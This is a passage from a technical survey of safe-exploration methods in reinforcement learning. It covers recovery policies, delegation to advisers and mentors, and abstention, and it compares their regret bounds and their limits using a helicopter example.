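| Go1 | 97 to 100% | 17,458 | 830 | 2.8-fold |
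| Ant | 70 to 91% | 37,600 | 866 | 2.0-fold |

The success rates come from one representative run per robot. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the recovery policy often failed, and two earlier methods of learning with a recovery policy led to about 52,000 and 55,000 falls, more than learning without one. Daneshmand and colleagues explain that the robot kept returning to states from which recovery failed and never learned to avoid them. SafeExplorer's agent did learn to avoid them, and with the recovery policy switched off after training, it fell 90 times on average in the evaluation, compared with 939 for PPO. A bad enough recovery policy still does more harm than good, as on another robot, Walker2D, where poor recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO.

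SafeExplorer makes falls rarer, but it still needs resets. If each recovery succeeds independently with a probability between 0.70 and 0.91, the chance that ten in a row succeed is between 3% and 39%. The simulator put the Ant robot back on its feet after each of its 866 falls, so a robot that a single fall would destroy could not have completed the training.

### Asking an adviser

In apprenticeship learning, a teacher demonstrates the task in advance. An agent can also ask an adviser for help during the run, whenever it is unsure. Kosoy proves a regret bound for such an agent in finite MDPs with traps. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and how the adviser behaves in it. At each step, it either acts itself or lets the adviser act and watches what happens.

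Kosoy assumes that the adviser never takes an action that reduces the reward achievable in the long run, and that in every state it takes the best action with at least some small probability. Any action the adviser sometimes takes is therefore safe. The agent takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it still considers possible, the adviser sometimes takes that action in the current state. Otherwise it delegates to the adviser, and what it observes helps it rule out hypotheses.

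The adviser doesn't have to be good at the task. If all actions are safe, it can choose at random and the agent will still learn to act almost optimally. For an agent that plans about H steps ahead, regret grows at most like H^(3/4) and the number of delegations like H^(1/4). With H = 10,000, these terms are 1,000 and 10, but the bounds multiply them by factors that grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, the worst-case regret bound is uninformative until H exceeds 10 trillion steps, even if we set its unspecified constant to 1.

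Cohen and colleagues designed their agent, Mentee, for a much wider range of environments than finite MDPs. Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor. It calculates how much it expects its beliefs to change if the mentor takes over for periods of various lengths, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. In an experiment with a simple non-ergodic environment and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

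This is only one simple environment, and the guarantee does not specify how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor. Plaut and colleagues also class it among the results that measure an agent's performance only from its current state. If Mentee falls into a trap while acting on its own, it can still satisfy the guarantee by doing as well as the mentor would from inside the trap.

### Learning from a mentor in an infinite state space

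Plaut and colleagues measure regret against a mentor who starts in the same state as the agent, so they count the loss from traps in full. They allow infinitely many states, each described by n numbers, because a real agent rarely sees exactly the same situation twice. The agent then has to use what the mentor did in one state to decide what to do in another.

They call the assumption that makes this possible local generalization. Let πᵐ(s) be the mentor's action in state s. For all states s and s′,

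‖P(· | s, πᵐ(s)) − P(· | s, πᵐ(s′))‖ ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

The left-hand side is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two actions assign to any set of next states. Suppose a pilot has shown the agent how to respond to a wind of 5 metres per second, and the wind is now 5.1. If the agent repeats that response, the result must be almost the same as if the pilot had responded to the new wind.

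This can fail where a small change matters a lot. For example, Plaut and colleagues note that the risk of cancer might jump when a spot on an X-ray reaches 3 mm. They reply that a better description of the states would not treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as similar. The agent doesn't need to have this description or know L, but it must measure exactly how far its current state is from earlier ones under a suitable description. They compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which remains an open problem.

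The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

1. **From constant feedback to occasional questions.** If the mentor's policy belongs to a known and simple enough class, an agent that is told the mentor's action after every step can learn to predict it with only about log T mistakes in T steps. An agent that asks at random about k times in T steps can use the same method, but its bound on mistakes is T/k times the bound for k steps.
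2. **From predicting to avoiding catastrophe.** The agent follows its prediction only if the mentor took the same action in an earlier state within distance r of the present one, in answer to a request for help in an unfamiliar state. Otherwise it asks for help. By local generalization, a wrong prediction then adds at most L·r to the risk of catastrophe at that step.
3. **From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** If an algorithm's total added risk is at most R however the risks are distributed, subject to local generalization, the probabilities of the states it visits stay close to the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues show that its regret in the MDP is then at most about T·R.

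With n = 2 and a million steps, their settings are k = 100,000 and r = 0.01. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the agent makes about 10 wrong predictions, each adding a risk of 0.01, for a total of 0.1. The regret is therefore at most about 100,000. The agent also asks roughly 100,000 questions.

In general, regret and the number of questions both grow at most like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms. Both are sublinear, so the agent approaches the mentor's performance and needs less and less help. But the exponent is close to 1 when n is large, because the agent has to ask questions throughout an n-dimensional space. The table shows how many steps this term takes to fall to 10% and 1% of T, ignoring constants and logarithms.

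| Numbers describing a state (n) | Steps until 10% | Steps until 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| 3 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| 12 | 10²⁶ | 10⁵² |

A helicopter's position, orientation and speeds take 12 numbers to describe. At ten steps per second, 10²⁶ steps would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ years. Traps do not cause this slow rate. Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier bound by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent, even though it is for infinite MDPs in which the agent can recover from every error. They suggest that giving the agent recorded data at the start could improve the bounds significantly, and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

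The mentor's policy must also come from a class that the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that local generalization is not enough without this limit. In the worst case, the agent either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor can avoid one with certainty.

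### Is there a trustworthy mentor?

Kosoy's adviser has to meet the same standard of certainty that Moldovan and Abbeel found too strict for the agent. Suppose the toy helicopter earns reward by taking off and landing. Practising even once with any risk of a crash then reduces its expected long-run reward, so the adviser is never allowed to practise. Real pilots take such risks, as Abbeel and Ng's first crash shows.

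Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to make mistakes, but their guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance. If the mentor takes 1,000 practice steps, each with a 0.1% risk of crashing the helicopter, the probability of a crash is about 63%, yet an agent that does the same has no regret. The mentor must also always respond to the same state in the same way, which a tired person may not do.

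Plaut and colleagues' model also assumes that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. A rover can stand still while it waits for instructions from Earth, but a helicopter needs a new command every tenth of a second, and no person can respond that quickly. A pilot could instead take over the controls for a while, but would have to be watching already.

Kosoy's argument that somebody already has the necessary knowledge is convincing for flying or surgery, but it does not cover tasks that nobody can do yet or states that no expert has ever been in.

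Relying on a mentor therefore works best when the task is familiar, leaves time for questions, and already has an expert present. Plaut and colleagues give as examples of such cases a doctor overseeing a surgical robot and a backup driver in an autonomous car. The doctor fits the assumptions better, because the driver may have only a second or two to respond.

### When the agent can do nothing

As the number of AI systems grows, it may become impractical to give each one a human supervisor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) therefore studies an agent that has no mentor but can abstain. In each round, the agent observes a situation x, described by n numbers, and either abstains or commits. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Committing means following a policy the agent already has, and gives a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

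The existing policy works well in familiar situations, which the model represents by a positive reward for committing at the origin. The distance ‖x‖ from the origin measures how unfamiliar a situation is. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the agent learns about that reward only by committing.

Their first impossibility theorem shows why caution is necessary. Suppose the average distance of the situations from the origin is infinite, for example because the distance exceeds d with probability 1/d for every d above 1. Then there is a reward function for which any agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. To prove this, let the reward for committing be 1 − L‖x‖. In the first situation x₁, the agent loses at least L‖x₁‖ − 1 compared with abstaining, and this loss is always finite but has an infinite average.

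The theorem depends on such extreme situations being common enough. If the average distance is finite, the loss from a careless first attempt is at most L times that average, and an agent can make up for it over a long enough run.

The second theorem shows that no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee sublinear regret if all situations in a run of T rounds are at distance T from the origin. The proof uses two equally likely reward functions. Under one, committing always gives a reward of 1. Under the other, it gives 1 − L‖x‖, which is 1 − LT in every situation that occurs. The agent has no evidence about which function is the true one until it commits.

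- If it never commits, it loses T in the first case and nothing in the second, so its expected regret is T/2.
- If it ever commits, it loses at least LT − 1 in the second case, so its expected regret is at least (LT − 1)/2.

If the agent chooses at random whether to commit, its expected regret is at least the smaller of these two figures. Liaw and Plaut's printed proof ends with a weaker bound that can equal zero, but taking the weighted average of the two cases fixes this. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, the agent loses at least 499.5 on average, or about half the reward available in the first case. As in the Heaven or Hell problem, it cannot learn which case it is in without risking the loss.

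Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that experiments only where a mistake can do limited harm. The agent always abstains at distances much greater than ln T. It divides the remaining region into small cubes and commits in each until it has evidence that committing there is harmful. For a million rounds, ln T is 13.8, so the harm from a single mistake is at most about 14L.

They prove that regret is sublinear if the situations are independent draws from any fixed distribution. The first part of their bound grows like T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1), where n is the number of dimensions, and the second is T times the probability of a situation farther away than ln T. Ignoring constants, the first part falls below T only after about 24 million rounds for n = 1 and about 10²⁰ for n = 2.

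Liaw and Plaut point out that their model has no inescapable traps. Any single loss there becomes negligible if the run is long enough, whereas a wrecked helicopter loses more reward the longer the run lasts. In their model, the agent's choice also has no effect on which situation comes next. The results therefore support abstaining as a principle but provide no guarantee for MDPs with traps.

### Doing nothing in the air

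The assumption that abstaining is always safe is plausible for a parked rover or a program that can decline to answer. The toy helicopter can wait on the ground, but in the air it can only land or practise. A real helicopter has a similar problem in the air. "Doing nothing" could mean holding the controls still, but then a gust may tip the helicopter over. It could also mean hovering, but that requires constant corrections and has to end before the fuel runs out.

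The agent could also abstain by landing, but landing is a return policy and is safe only in states from which it works. Suppose an immediate landing in a strong gust fails 5% of the time, while flying on to calmer air and landing there fails 1% of the time. In that gust, an agent that always lands when it is unsure takes five times the risk it would take by flying on first.

Novice pilots keep a harmless option available by limiting which states they enter. They stay low, where they can always shut the helicopter down safely. Liaw and Plaut's agent cannot limit its states this way because its choices do not affect the next situation. Goodall's shield can, and before each action it checks that the backup controller will probably still be able to bring the machine back. A machine in motion therefore needs the same knowledge to abstain safely as to return safely. It usually needs that knowledge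 to ask for help as well, because it has to do something while it waits for an answer.

| Method | What replaces ergodicity | Result | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP, by Turchetta and colleagues | known deterministic moves, a safe start, a smooth safety function | safe exploration of the whole reachable safe region, with a chosen probability | chance failures, terrain rougher than assumed |
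| GoOSE, by Turchetta and colleagues | the same | significantly less data needed in experiments | the same |
| Analogies, by Roderick and colleagues | a safe start and a reliable rule for comparing states | safe learning with unknown, random transitions | useful actions that always carry a small risk |
| Shielding, by Goodall | a backup controller with a robust invariant set | a chosen probability of safety over the whole run, given an accurate model | early training, machines with only a small invariant set |
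| SafeExplorer, by Daneshmand and colleagues | a fallible recovery policy, and resets after falls | 21 to 255 times fewer falls than PPO in simulation, not counting recovery training | machines that cannot survive a fall, very poor recovery policies |
| Delegation, by Kosoy | an adviser who never enters traps, and finitely many hypotheses | sublinear regret with few delegations | advisers who take small risks, long lists of hypotheses |
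| Mentee, by Cohen and colleagues | a mentor who explores for the agent | performance at least equal to the mentor's in the limit | traps that the agent enters before it has learned enough |
| Asking for help, by Plaut and colleagues | a mentor with a learnable policy, and local generalization | sublinear regret and sublinear questions with traps and infinitely many states | states described by many numbers, slow or unreliable mentors |
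| Abstaining, by Liaw and Plaut | a harmless "do nothing" action and smooth rewards | sublinear regret for independent situations from a fixed distribution | machines in motion, permanent traps |
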